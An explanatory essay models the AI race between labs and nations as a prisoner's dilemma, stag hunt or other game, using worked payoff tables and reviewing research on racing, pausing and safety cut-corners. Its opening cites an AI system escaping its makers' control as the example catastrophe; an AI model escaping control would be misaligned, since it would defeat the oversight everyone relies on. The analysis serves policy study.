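# The AI race as a stag hunt and a commons problem: competition and shared risk between AI labs and nations

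## Rivals with a common danger: the games and their terms

The AI race is the competition among companies, and among states, to be first with the most capable artificial intelligence. A small number of companies build the most advanced systems: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and a few others in China. The two countries' governments also compete, partly through those companies. They all compete for things that are scarce. Few researchers know how to train a leading system, and one who moves to a rival takes that knowledge along. Revenue from customers pays for the next system, and companies mostly win customers from each other. Only one player at a time can hold the technological lead, which companies want for profit and governments want for military and political power.

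The same players share the danger of catastrophe, which here means a disaster that one developer's AI causes and that harms every player, including that developer. The usual example is an AI system that escapes its makers' control. A player can lower this risk through restraint, either by pausing (halting the development of new capabilities) or by pacing (keeping development slow enough for safety work to keep up). Or it can race, developing capabilities at full speed and doing only the safety work that does not slow progress.

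Why would AI labs or nations race if they would all be better off if everyone held back? Perhaps each would gain by breaking an agreement, so no agreement lasts. Or perhaps none would want to break it, but they race out of caution because they don't trust the others to keep it. These situations look the same from the outside. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is useful here mainly because it can tell the two cases apart.

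### The prisoner's dilemma and the pasture

In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, ran an experiment on players who cannot make binding agreements and whose gains do not always come at each other's expense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to that work and its story to another mathematician, Albert Tucker. Two robbers sit in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. They both get early parole if both confess, and a token sentence if both keep silent. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but if both confess, they end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

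Four payoffs describe any such situation between two similar players. T (temptation) is what a player gets from racing alone, R (reward) is what each gets if both hold back, P (punishment) is what each gets if both race, and S (sucker) is what a player gets from holding back while the other races. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

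| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, a choice that is best whatever the others do. Mutual racing is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. Both players prefer mutual restraint (the top left cell) to mutual racing, but each would gain by switching from restraint to racing.

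Hardin (1968), in *Tragedy of the Commons*, described the same logic with many players. Hardin, a biologist, was writing about population growth, but he opened with the nuclear arms race. He cited two scientists who had concluded that both sides were gaining military power and losing security, and that the problem had no technical solution. His example, taken from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd, is a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, which Hardin counts as nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing, so the owner bears only a fraction of −1. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the grass is gone.

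A tragedy requires the damage to exceed the gain. Taken literally, those figures make the two equal, since an animal brings in 1 and does 1 of damage to the whole group, so the herdsmen come out level. Suppose instead that there are ten herdsmen, and each extra animal earns its owner 1 but does 2 of damage, shared equally by the group. The owner bears only 0.2 of that damage, so adding an animal leaves him 0.8 better off whatever the others do. If all ten add an animal, each gains 1 and bears 2 of damage, which leaves everyone worse off than if nobody had added any. This is a commons problem, in which users overuse a shared resource because each gains from using it while all bear the damage. With these numbers, it is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players.

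Hardin had no faith in appeals to conscience. He argued that a herdsman who holds back when asked also suspects that the others privately take him for a simpleton, and that in the long run people who ignore such appeals crowd out those who heed them. His distrust of goodwill is reasonable given his payoffs, because a herdsman who knew for certain that the other nine would hold back would still gain 0.8 from one more animal. Hardin recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", on the model of taxes and parking fines. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later found many real commons whose users had set and policed their own limits.

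### The deer and the hare

In his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755), Rousseau told a story that resembles the pasture but describes a different game. He imagined that early humans joined forces when they had a common need and parted once they had met it, with no lasting obligations. Each man understood that they could catch a deer only if he stayed at his post. But if a hare ran past within reach, he went after it "without scruple", and once he had it he cared little that his companions had lost their prey.

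Rousseau's explanation was that these men lacked foresight and did not think even about the next day. Game theorists introduced distrust later, when they rebuilt the story, and they had to add much else. The philosopher Skyrms (2001) notes in *The Stag Hunt* that Rousseau did not specify what a hare is worth compared with a share of the deer, or how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays at his post. Skyrms assumes that a hare is worth 3 and that anyone can catch one alone, whatever the others do. A share of the stag is worth 4, but nobody can catch a stag alone, so a hunter who waits at his post while the other chases a hare gets 0.

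| Stag hunt | B hunts stag (restrains) | B hunts hare (races) |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag (restrains)** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare (races)** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Neither choice is dominant now, because each player does best to hunt whatever the other hunts. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria, and both players prefer the one in which they hunt stag. In general, a stag hunt, or assurance game, is a game in which restraint is best if the other restrains and racing is best if the other races (R > T and P > S), and mutual restraint is better for both than mutual racing (R > P). A hunter in this game has no reason to cheat a partner who cooperates, and hunts hare only to avoid ending up with nothing.

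So how sure must he be of the other before he lets the hare go? Call the probability that the other hunts stag q. Waiting for the stag is worth 4q on average, the hare is worth 3 for certain, and 4q exceeds 3 only when q is above 75%. A hunter with no idea what the other will do, who puts the odds at fifty-fifty, expects 2 from the stag and should take the hare. That makes hare hunting the risk-dominant equilibrium: the one a player should choose if it thinks the other equally likely to do either thing. For any stag hunt the threshold is

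q > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)].

P − S is what a player loses by holding back if the other races, and R − T is what it gains by holding back if the other does too. Racing is risk dominant whenever P − S is greater than R − T, so the sizes of the payoffs matter. If a share of the stag were worth 10 instead of 4, the threshold would fall to 30% and the cautious hunter would stay at his post.

Cooperation is harder in larger groups. *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) defines the game for any number of players, with a safe choice that has a fixed payoff and a risky one whose payoff rises as more players choose it. In the extreme case, the hunt fails if a single hunter leaves. With Skyrms's payoffs and ten hunters who decide independently, each has to be about 97% sure of each of the nine others for the overall odds to pass 75%. Skyrms quotes a similar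 observation from David Hume, who wrote in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot.

Skyrms is also pessimistic about how a group that hunts hare could switch to hunting stag. In standard models, where players tend to adopt whatever has been working best and occasionally try something at random, the group spends nearly all its time hunting hare. Stag hunting becomes more likely when players can choose their partners, because stag hunters learn to seek each other out and then prosper. Choosing partners probably helps less in an AI race, since a careful developer that avoids its reckless rivals still faces the risk they create.

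### From hunters to armed states

The political scientist Robert Jervis applied the stag hunt to arms races in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He ranks a state's outcomes from best to worst: cooperation and disarmament (R), being armed while others are disarmed (T), an arms competition with a high risk of war (P), and being disarmed while others are armed (S). If a state instead prefers winning the race alone to not racing at all, the order changes from R > T > P > S to T > R > P > S, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

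A state may defect even when cooperation is its first choice, because it fears that the other side does not understand the situation, cannot control its impulses, or distrusts a third party. Voicing this suspicion makes defection more likely, because the others then have more reason to expect it and to defect first.

Jervis thought that states face three further problems that hunters do not. A government that is content today cannot bind its successors, so even a sincere promise may not last. States often try to protect what they have by controlling territory or resources beyond their borders, which alarms others with a stake there. The third problem is the security dilemma, in which many of the measures that make one state safer make others less safe. Britain, for example, needed a strong navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy inevitably threatened every country with a coast,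 trade or colonies.

Sometimes rivals do not consider mutual restraint at all. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its writer compared what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, but did not consider the case in which neither did. He concluded that Britain should build.

Jervis argued that cooperation becomes more likely when R or S rises, T or P falls, or each side becomes more confident that the other will cooperate. The first four changes lower the threshold in the formula above, and the fifth raises q towards it. He put the most weight on S, the payoff from being exploited. A starving hunter will chase the hare even if he likes venison and trusts his companions, since one failed hunt would kill him. Americans debating a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb disagreed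 partly about S. Opponents believed the United States had enough of a margin to survive the Soviet Union getting ahead, while supporters believed that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain.

Other rankings give other games. In chicken, each player wants to race only if the other does not (T > R > S > P), like two drivers heading at each other. In harmony, restraint is dominant for both players, so no problem arises. In deadlock, racing is dominant and both players prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint, so there is nothing to negotiate. Jervis warned that if mutual racing becomes the worst outcome of all, the players move into chicken, where each tries to look too stubborn to back down. Strictly, this happens only if T is above R. If both players already prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, making mutual racing worse than S removes the last reason to race, and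 the game becomes harmony.

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship to chicken and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. This is a reasonable first guess, but a capability race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the racers rank the possible outcomes as that game requires. Their ranking depends on how likely they think catastrophe is and how much they expect to gain by winning.

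### Why the diagnosis matters

Suppose the game is the prisoner's dilemma in the first table, and A is certain that B will restrain. A still races and gets 4. Better information about B therefore doesn't lead A to restrain, and the payoffs have to change. If an outside authority or a treaty penalizes a lone racer by 1.5, T falls from 4 to 2.5, which is below R, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

Repetition can have a similar effect. Skyrms considers a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs, but with a 60% chance of another round after each one. Each player either always races or follows a conditional rule, which is to hold back until the other races and then race in every later round. Two players who follow the conditional rule average 7.5 each over the whole game, while a player who always races against that rule averages 7. Two constant racers average 5 each, and a conditional player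 who meets a constant racer averages 4. Racing against a conditional player is therefore no longer the better choice, but this game is also a stag hunt, so trust still matters. A player does better by following the conditional rule only if they are more than two-thirds sure that the other will follow it too.

In a stag hunt, well-founded confidence in the other side may be enough to secure cooperation. Jervis pointed to inspection, a form of verification, which means any method by which one party can check that another keeps to an agreed limit. He also suggested breaking one large bargain into many small ones, so that a betrayal does little damage and shows up early. Both measures give warning, but neither can guarantee what a government will want in ten years. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, a 1983 article in the *American Political Science Review*, argues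 that both games are usually inadequate models of international conflict, and calls for better models of how agreements hold without a world government. That is a fair caution against basing a treaty on a four-cell payoff table, but negotiators still have to judge whether the other side would cheat if it were sure of being safe.

Getting that judgement wrong is dangerous in either direction. Jervis argued that two states that want only to keep what they have can arm themselves into a conflict neither had reason for, because each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression. Britain made the opposite mistake in the 1930s, when it treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom a fair settlement would satisfy. That policy would have suited a Germany that wanted only security.

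## When two racers face a prisoner's dilemma and when a stag hunt

Whether a rival would cheat even if it expected the other side to hold back depends on how much it would gain by racing alone, how likely a catastrophe would be if it raced, and how bad that catastrophe would be. Writers on the AI race disagree about whether it is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt mostly because their estimates of these three quantities differ widely.

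### A prize of 10

Two players compete for a prize worth 10. They split it equally unless one of them races alone, in which case the racer takes everything. A catastrophe destroys the prize and also costs each player an amount L. Its probability is zero if both pause, q1 if one races and q2 if both race. The four payoffs are then:

- R = 5
- T = 10(1 − q1) − q1L
- S = −q1L
- P = 5(1 − q2) − q2L

A player that holds back while the other races wins nothing if the racer succeeds and shares the catastrophe if the racer fails.

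Suppose q1 is 10% and q2 is 15%. The added risk of catastrophe from a player's decision to race is then 10 percentage points if the other player pauses and 5 points if the other is already racing. Racing alone beats mutual restraint if 9 − 0.1L > 5, which means L is below 40. Racing against a racer beats holding back if 4.25 − 0.15L > −0.1L, which means L is below 85. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when L is below 40, a stag hunt from 40 to 85, and harmony above 85.

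| L | T | R | P | S | Game | Confidence needed to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 5 | 1.25 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma | Even certainty is not enough |
| 45 | 4.5 | 5 | −2.5 | −4.5 | Stag hunt | 80% |
| 60 | 3 | 5 | −4.75 | −6 | Stag hunt | 38% |
| 100 | −1 | 5 | −10.75 | −10 | Harmony | None |

The last column applies the stag-hunt formula. At L = 45, a player loses 2 by holding back against a racer (P − S) and gains only 0.5 by holding back with a partner (R − T), so it has to be 80% sure that the other will hold back too. At L = 60, the loss is 1.25 and the gain is 2, so about 38% confidence is enough. The loss and gain are equal at L = 55, so above that value a player with no idea what the other will do should hold back.

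In the row for L = 45, two racers expect to lose 2.5 each, which is worse than if the prize had never existed. Each still races if it expects the other to, because it would expect to lose 4.5 if it held back.

An L of 40 means that the catastrophe is four times as bad for each player as the whole prize is good. Anyone who thinks AI could kill everyone would presumably choose a much higher number. The borders between the games also move with the probabilities. If both risks were a tenth as large (1% and 1.5%), the prisoner's dilemma would last until L = 490 and harmony would begin only at 985. In general, racing alone stops being worthwhile once q1 × (10 + L) exceeds 5. Two governments that agree on how bad a catastrophe would be could therefore still be in different games if one thinks it ten times less likely than the other does.

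### How much danger one more racer adds

On the original figures, a player who puts L at 100 should pause even if its rival races, but only because a second racer adds 5 percentage points of risk. Suppose instead that one racer is enough to create all the danger, so that q1 and q2 are both 15%. A player whose rival is racing then faces an expected loss of 0.15L whether it races or pauses. L cancels out of the comparison, and racing leaves the player 4.25 better off. The game therefore never becomes a harmony game, however large L is.

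L still counts if the rival pauses, because the player's own decision then creates the danger. The prisoner's dilemma ends at about L = 23, a lower value than before, and above that the game is a stag hunt. As L rises, a player needs less confidence that the rival will pause before pausing too, falling from 57% at L = 45 to 27% at L = 100.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who work at RAND, build the same feature into a model of the United States and China in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. The two countries race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to an economy or a military. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives A, while the other receives B. At equal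 pace each has an even chance of being first, but a country that stays at the baseline while the other accelerates has a probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

A country that accelerates against a baseline rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that gain is larger than c, and a stag hunt (Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game) if c is larger. With A = 10, B = 0 and x = 0.1, the gain is 4, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is 3 and a stag hunt if c is 5. The confidence a country needs in its rival is the gain divided by c, which is 80% if c is 5 and 10% if c is 40. It never reaches zero, because a country whose rival has already accelerated loses c whatever it does. Despite its title, the report finds that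 the race may be either game.

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches a similar turning point in more steps. Root begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the two countries would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when the model includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time.

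Because L cancels, the economist Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that no catastrophe, however large, would deter a race that is already under way. In his model, the first player to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower. The leader has spent I. With probability π the AGI is safe and the leader gains V, while the follower, in the winner-takes-all version, gains nothing. Otherwise a catastrophe occurs and each loses D. The leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. Because the D term is the same for both, a player would rather lead than follow whenever πV is greater than I.

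With π = 85%, I = 1, D = 100 and V = 10, the leader expects to lose 7.5 and the follower 15, so deploying loses on average but is still better than following. The prize would have to be worth about 18.8 for the leader to break even, but only more than about 1.2 for leading to beat following. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". It widens as the catastrophe gets worse. If D is 1,000, the leader needs a prize of about 178 to break even, but the threshold for preferring to lead is still about 1.2.

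The algebra is right, but it compares only leading with following and leaves out the outcome in which neither player deploys. In the worked example, it compares P with S but never T with R. Tan's own contrast with nuclear war shows how much this omission matters. In a nuclear stand-off, he argues, a state that waits survives, so the more destructive the war, the more a state must stand to gain before it strikes first. His formula for that case is the same as his formula for the AI leader's break-even prize. The two cases differ in what he assumes about the rival, who stays put in the nuclear case and deploys at the same risk in the AI case.

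Tan defends his view by saying that Abraham and colleagues describe the moment before a race starts, whereas he describes a race in which the rival's acceleration is the default. This is coherent and may be true of a race's last weeks. But he also accepts that the leader could put safety first if it had reliable evidence that its rival could not deploy for a long time. Once such evidence can change a player's choice, the size of the catastrophe matters again. It is also unclear whether both sides are in the race he describes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, write that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If they are right, the United States cannot yet justify racing by saying that the danger will be the same whatever it does.

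A player can even believe that the risk it adds by racing is negative. Suppose a developer thinks its AGI would be safe with 90% probability and its rival's with 85%. It then believes that deploying first cuts the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, which is worth 5 if D = 100 and 50 if D = 1,000. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". When players each think they are the more careful one, those who fear catastrophe most have the strongest reason to hurry. At least one of two such players must be wrong, but learning each other's intentions wouldn't settle the matter because they disagree about competence.

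In the reverse case, the second racer adds a great deal of risk, perhaps because a close finish makes both sides drop their tests. If q1 is 5%, q2 is 50% and L is 20, then T = 8.5, R = 5, S = −1 and P = −7.5, which is a game of chicken. Since stubbornness is an advantage in chicken, a player that announces it will race regardless may only be bargaining. Abraham and colleagues consider chicken unrealistic for AGI, but in their model c is fixed as soon as one country accelerates, which rules out the most natural way for chicken to arise. Their own list of changes that would alter the game includes a cost that rises with the second racer.

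### What the winner gets

The examples so far assume that a lone racer takes the whole prize. If it took 7 and left 3 for the other player, with risks of 10% and 15% as before, the prisoner's dilemma would end at L = 13 instead of 40, and harmony would begin at L = 31 instead of 85. A smaller winner's advantage lowers T, the payoff from cheating, and raises S, the payoff from being cheated.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that two racers do not face a prisoner's dilemma even if the winner would dominate the world. They criticise proposals for an American crash programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. Supporters of such a programme assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman grant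 both assumptions and examine what else would have to be true.

A decisive advantage, they reason, would have to include the power to defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent. A nuclear-armed rival that saw a project to build such a system would regard it as a threat to its existence, and might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. The advantage would also have to come from a very fast jump in capability, since a gradual rise would let others keep up. But developers are most likely to lose control during a fast jump, because their safety methods would have to work on systems far beyond any they had tested. If the project did succeed, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens, which would make a coup much easier. The kind of advantage that makes racing attractive therefore also gives reason to think that the winner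 would regret having raced.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back (R) and 1 if both race (P). If only one races, it gets 2 (T) and the other gets 0 (S). These values come from reading the column player's number first, as their argument requires. With these payoffs, a state needs to be only about 11% sure that its rival will hold back for holding back to be its own better choice, so they can say that verification "could be far from perfect" and still work.

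Another example in the same paper requires much more confidence in China. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers equally disastrous whether or not China keeps control. The United States therefore builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. This is still a stag hunt, since the United States would stop if it were certain that China had stopped, but a treaty would have to provide far more confidence than the 11% needed in the earlier example.

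The argument that a "non-negligible" danger is enough to make the race a trust dilemma also has a gap. Such a danger can make both states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but players in a prisoner's dilemma have the same preference. In the worked example at L = 20, a lone racer runs a 10% risk of catastrophe and both players much prefer the 5 from mutual restraint to the 1.25 from a mutual race, yet each would race alone to get 7. A stag hunt also requires that racing alone be worse than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman get this partly from the dangers they list and partly from assuming that states want security above all. A state that wants only to survive gains nothing extra by winning the race, so any sizeable risk is reason enough to stop, but that risk may not be enough for a state that would enjoy dominating the others.

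A supporter of racing can also accept that the winner would gain a decisive advantage but doubt the risks, or argue that the winner would gain some advantage but not a decisive one. Rendall and colleagues, who share most of Katzke and Futerman's worries, report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and the view of others that spying would soon erode any lead. If so, the winner gains less and its rivals have less reason to attack, so both the temptation to race and the danger of war shrink. Whether the racers face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt then depends on which shrinks faster, and that is hard to say.

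### A leader and a follower

The players so far have been equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a contest for superintelligence between a Frontrunner and a Laggard. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe does harm C, where C = 1 is as bad as a safe win is good. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A country that pauses causes none. It slows down rather than stopping, so it can still finish first, and "pacing" would be a more accurate name.

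Suppose that a country would win with probability p if both made the same choice. It prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C > (W / 0.15)(1 − e^(−B))(1 − p) − 1,

and it prefers to pause even against a racing rival if

C > (0.85W / 0.15)(e^B − 1)(1 − p) − 1.

Here B is 0.15 divided by σ, the uncertainty about the technology. If σ is small, a small advantage in speed or capability almost decides the race, but as σ grows, the result depends more on chance.

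For two equal countries with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds for C are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6 both countries race, a case that Roussel and colleagues call Preemption and that includes the prisoner's dilemma. From 1.6 to 8.9 they are in Trust, which is the stag hunt. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does. Safe Harmony is possible because a pausing country sometimes wins. A lone racer beats a pausing equal 82% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is about 12% with one racer and 15% with two. If C is high enough, the added risk of just under 3 percentage points is reason for the second country to pause.

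Reducing W to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9, consistent with the effect of a smaller winner's advantage in the worked example. Raising σ to 0.2 lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because a country that is less sure what it will gain from speed has less reason to take risks to go faster.

A gap between the players changes the game more. If the Frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning an equal contest, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 again, it now prefers to pause when the Laggard does, even if C is zero. Once C passes 1, it pauses even if the Laggard races. The Laggard keeps racing until C reaches 3.7, even if the Frontrunner has paused. Between those values, the Frontrunner pauses while the Laggard tries to overtake it, a case that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Above 3.7 both pause. No value of C produces a stag hunt here, and by their formulas the stag hunt disappears once the Frontrunner's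 chance passes about 79%. Distrust is thus mainly a problem in close races, because in a lopsided one the Laggard may keep racing even when it trusts the Frontrunner to pause.

The worked example gives a simple reason for this. Under an agreement that locks in the current order, whoever is behind gives up much more. If a pause froze the leader's position, the leader might expect 8 of the prize and the follower only 2. With q1 at 10%, the leader would then have reason to break the agreement only if L were below 10, but the follower would have reason to break it for any L below 70.

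These results depend heavily on the 15% figure. Roussel and colleagues take it from surveys of AI researchers, in which median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of respondents see at least a 10% chance of outcomes about that bad. The surveys cover how dangerous researchers think advanced AI is, but not how much of the danger comes from racing. In the model, all of it does, since a country that pauses runs no risk. If careful development also carried a risk of, say, 5%, racing would add less, and cheating on a pause would stay attractive at higher values of C.

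Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they expect it to grow as governments and the public take the risk more seriously. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. But anyone can check the formulas, and a sceptic can identify the number they think is wrong.

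### If both sides would rather race

Some people want the race to go ahead because they think that the gains from AI are large, the risk is small, and delay wastes the gains. If both players think this, the game is a deadlock. Both prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause, so there is no cooperation problem to solve.

Deadlock cannot occur in the worked example, because two players that pause get the same prize as two that race, without the danger. The example favors pausing by assuming that delay does not reduce the prize. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth as much as $17.1–25.6 trillion a year worldwide, and people can die waiting for a medical treatment that is delayed by ten years. Suppose that delay reduces the value of the whole prize from 10 to 6, so that R is 3, and that the risk is 1% with one racer and 2% with two. At L = 45, T is 9.45, P is 4, R is 3 and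 S is −0.45. Since P exceeds R, both players are right to prefer racing together to pausing together, as they would be for any L below 95.

Abraham and colleagues consider a case in which mutual acceleration is best for both countries. They dismiss it as implausible because it requires c to be negative, which they take to mean that an uncontrolled AGI is a benefit. But in their single-round model, AGI is worth the same whether it comes early or late. If c were the cost of acceleration minus the value of getting AGI sooner, a negative c would mean only that speed is worth more than the risk it brings. Roussel and colleagues also leave out the cost of delay. Neither model is evidence against deadlock, because both exclude by assumption the gain that would produce it.

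Another argument for speed, made by the political scientist Sarah Kreps in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), is that it might make the world more stable. Rendall and colleagues oppose racing but acknowledge that AGI could ease conflicts over scarce resources, help monitor arms control agreements and make misjudgements in a crisis less likely. Such benefits would raise P, the payoff from a mutual race.

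Many arguments against a pause mix deadlock with fear of the rival. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as warning that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". If China paused too, the delay and the bureaucracy would be just as bad, but the advantage to China would disappear. It is useful to ask opponents of a pause whether they would still oppose it if the other side had demonstrably stopped. Those who would because they think the benefits of AI should not wait are describing deadlock, while those who would because they want to win are describing a prisoner's dilemma.

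The optimistic view depends on quite specific numbers. With the delay cost above but the original risks of 10% and 15%, mutual racing beats mutual pausing only if L is below about 8, so a catastrophe must be less bad than the prize is good. Even if the risk when both race is only 2%, L must be below 95, which is less than ten times the prize. That could fit a disaster the world recovers from, but it is hard to defend for human extinction. The optimist's best argument is therefore that racing adds only a percentage point or two to a danger that exists anyway. This is a reasonable position, and nobody has measured the true figure. The cost of delay also matters to people who reject deadlock, because it extends the prisoner's dilemma to L = 60, from 40 in the original example. Fewer players therefore want to break a pause that wastes less of the prize.

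The two sides may also be in different games. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, which they list as a limitation of their model. Suppose one government accepts the original example with L = 60 and would pause if it were 38% sure that its rival would too, while the rival sees deadlock. The first government has no reason for that much confidence, so it races as well. Accurate inspections of both programmes would not change this, because the cautious government is right to fear that its rival will race. Inspections could help only after the rival changed its mind about the risk.

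## Models of speed against safety: the number of racers, their lead and their information

Developers usually decide how long to test a system before release and how many researchers to put on safety, rather than whether to race or pause outright. A little less testing or safety research makes them a little faster. Several models reduce these decisions to a single choice that all developers make at the same time, then calculate how dangerous the winner's system is likely to be. In these models, the risk from racing depends on how hard the rivals press each other, instead of being fixed.

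### What a lead is worth

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, set at random between 0 and a maximum µ, which represents its talent, money and other resources. Each then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s.

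A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a catastrophe. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, meaning how much a team minds a rival's victory. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) point out in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that the catastrophe only has to hit all developers equally, so it could be something less than the end of the world, such as a disaster that leads to a complete ban on the technology.

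Despite its name, enmity depends as much on fear of catastrophe as on hatred. In the earlier example with a prize of 10, where the loser gets nothing and each player loses L in a catastrophe, enmity equals 10/(10 + L). A player who puts L at 40 has an enmity of 0.2, and one who puts it at 490 has an enmity of 0.02.

Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by going just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up overtakes if

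s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which means s > Δ/e.

So the leader chooses s = Δ/e, the most safety possible without falling behind, or full safety if Δ is at least e.

If two teams have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.6 and an enmity (e) of 0.8, the lead (Δ) is 0.4. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of catastrophe is 50%. If the leader chose 0.7, the runner-up would get an expected payoff of 0.14 by letting it win and nearly 0.3 by overtaking. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) generalise the model in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* and give the runner-up's safety level as (1 − e)Δ/e, which is 0.1 here. Both teams then score 0.5, and the runner-up's expected payoff is 0.1 whether it overtakes or not. The leader would take full precautions if its lead were 0.8, but none if the teams were level, and catastrophe would then be certain.

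Two equal teams get to that point through a series of prisoner's dilemmas. With enmity still at 0.8, each expects 0.6 if both take full precautions, since each wins half the time. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins for certain and gets 0.9, while the other gets 0.18. If both cut, each expects 0.54. Each team does better by cutting whatever the other does, so trust alone doesn't help. The same temptation returns at 0.9, at 0.8 and at each level down to that point.

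The temptation survives at low enmity only because Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams can cut safety by any amount, however small, and that the slightest advantage wins the race. If the smallest cut that made any difference instead lowered safety by 10 points, then at an enmity of 0.1, T would be 0.9, R 0.95, P 0.855 and S 0.81, which is a stag hunt. The border between the two games would lie at an enmity of 0.2, which corresponds to L = 40, the same border as in the earlier example. The result that equally matched teams always cut corners therefore holds only if tiny differences decide who wins. That seems doubtful for AI, where skipping one more day of tests would seldom determine who finishes first.

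### More teams, more enmity, more information

The effect of extra teams is easiest to see when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Without this information, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

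If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is the extra risk of catastrophe, but this matters only in the cases where the team would have won anyway, so it comes to ε/n. The two balance at

s = µ/(en), or full safety if that is more than 1.

Doubling the number of teams halves the harm each can expect from cutting corners, because each is half as likely to be the one whose carelessness matters. It doesn't change what each gains by cutting corners. Enmity increases that gain, because the more a team minds losing, the more it values a slightly better chance of winning.

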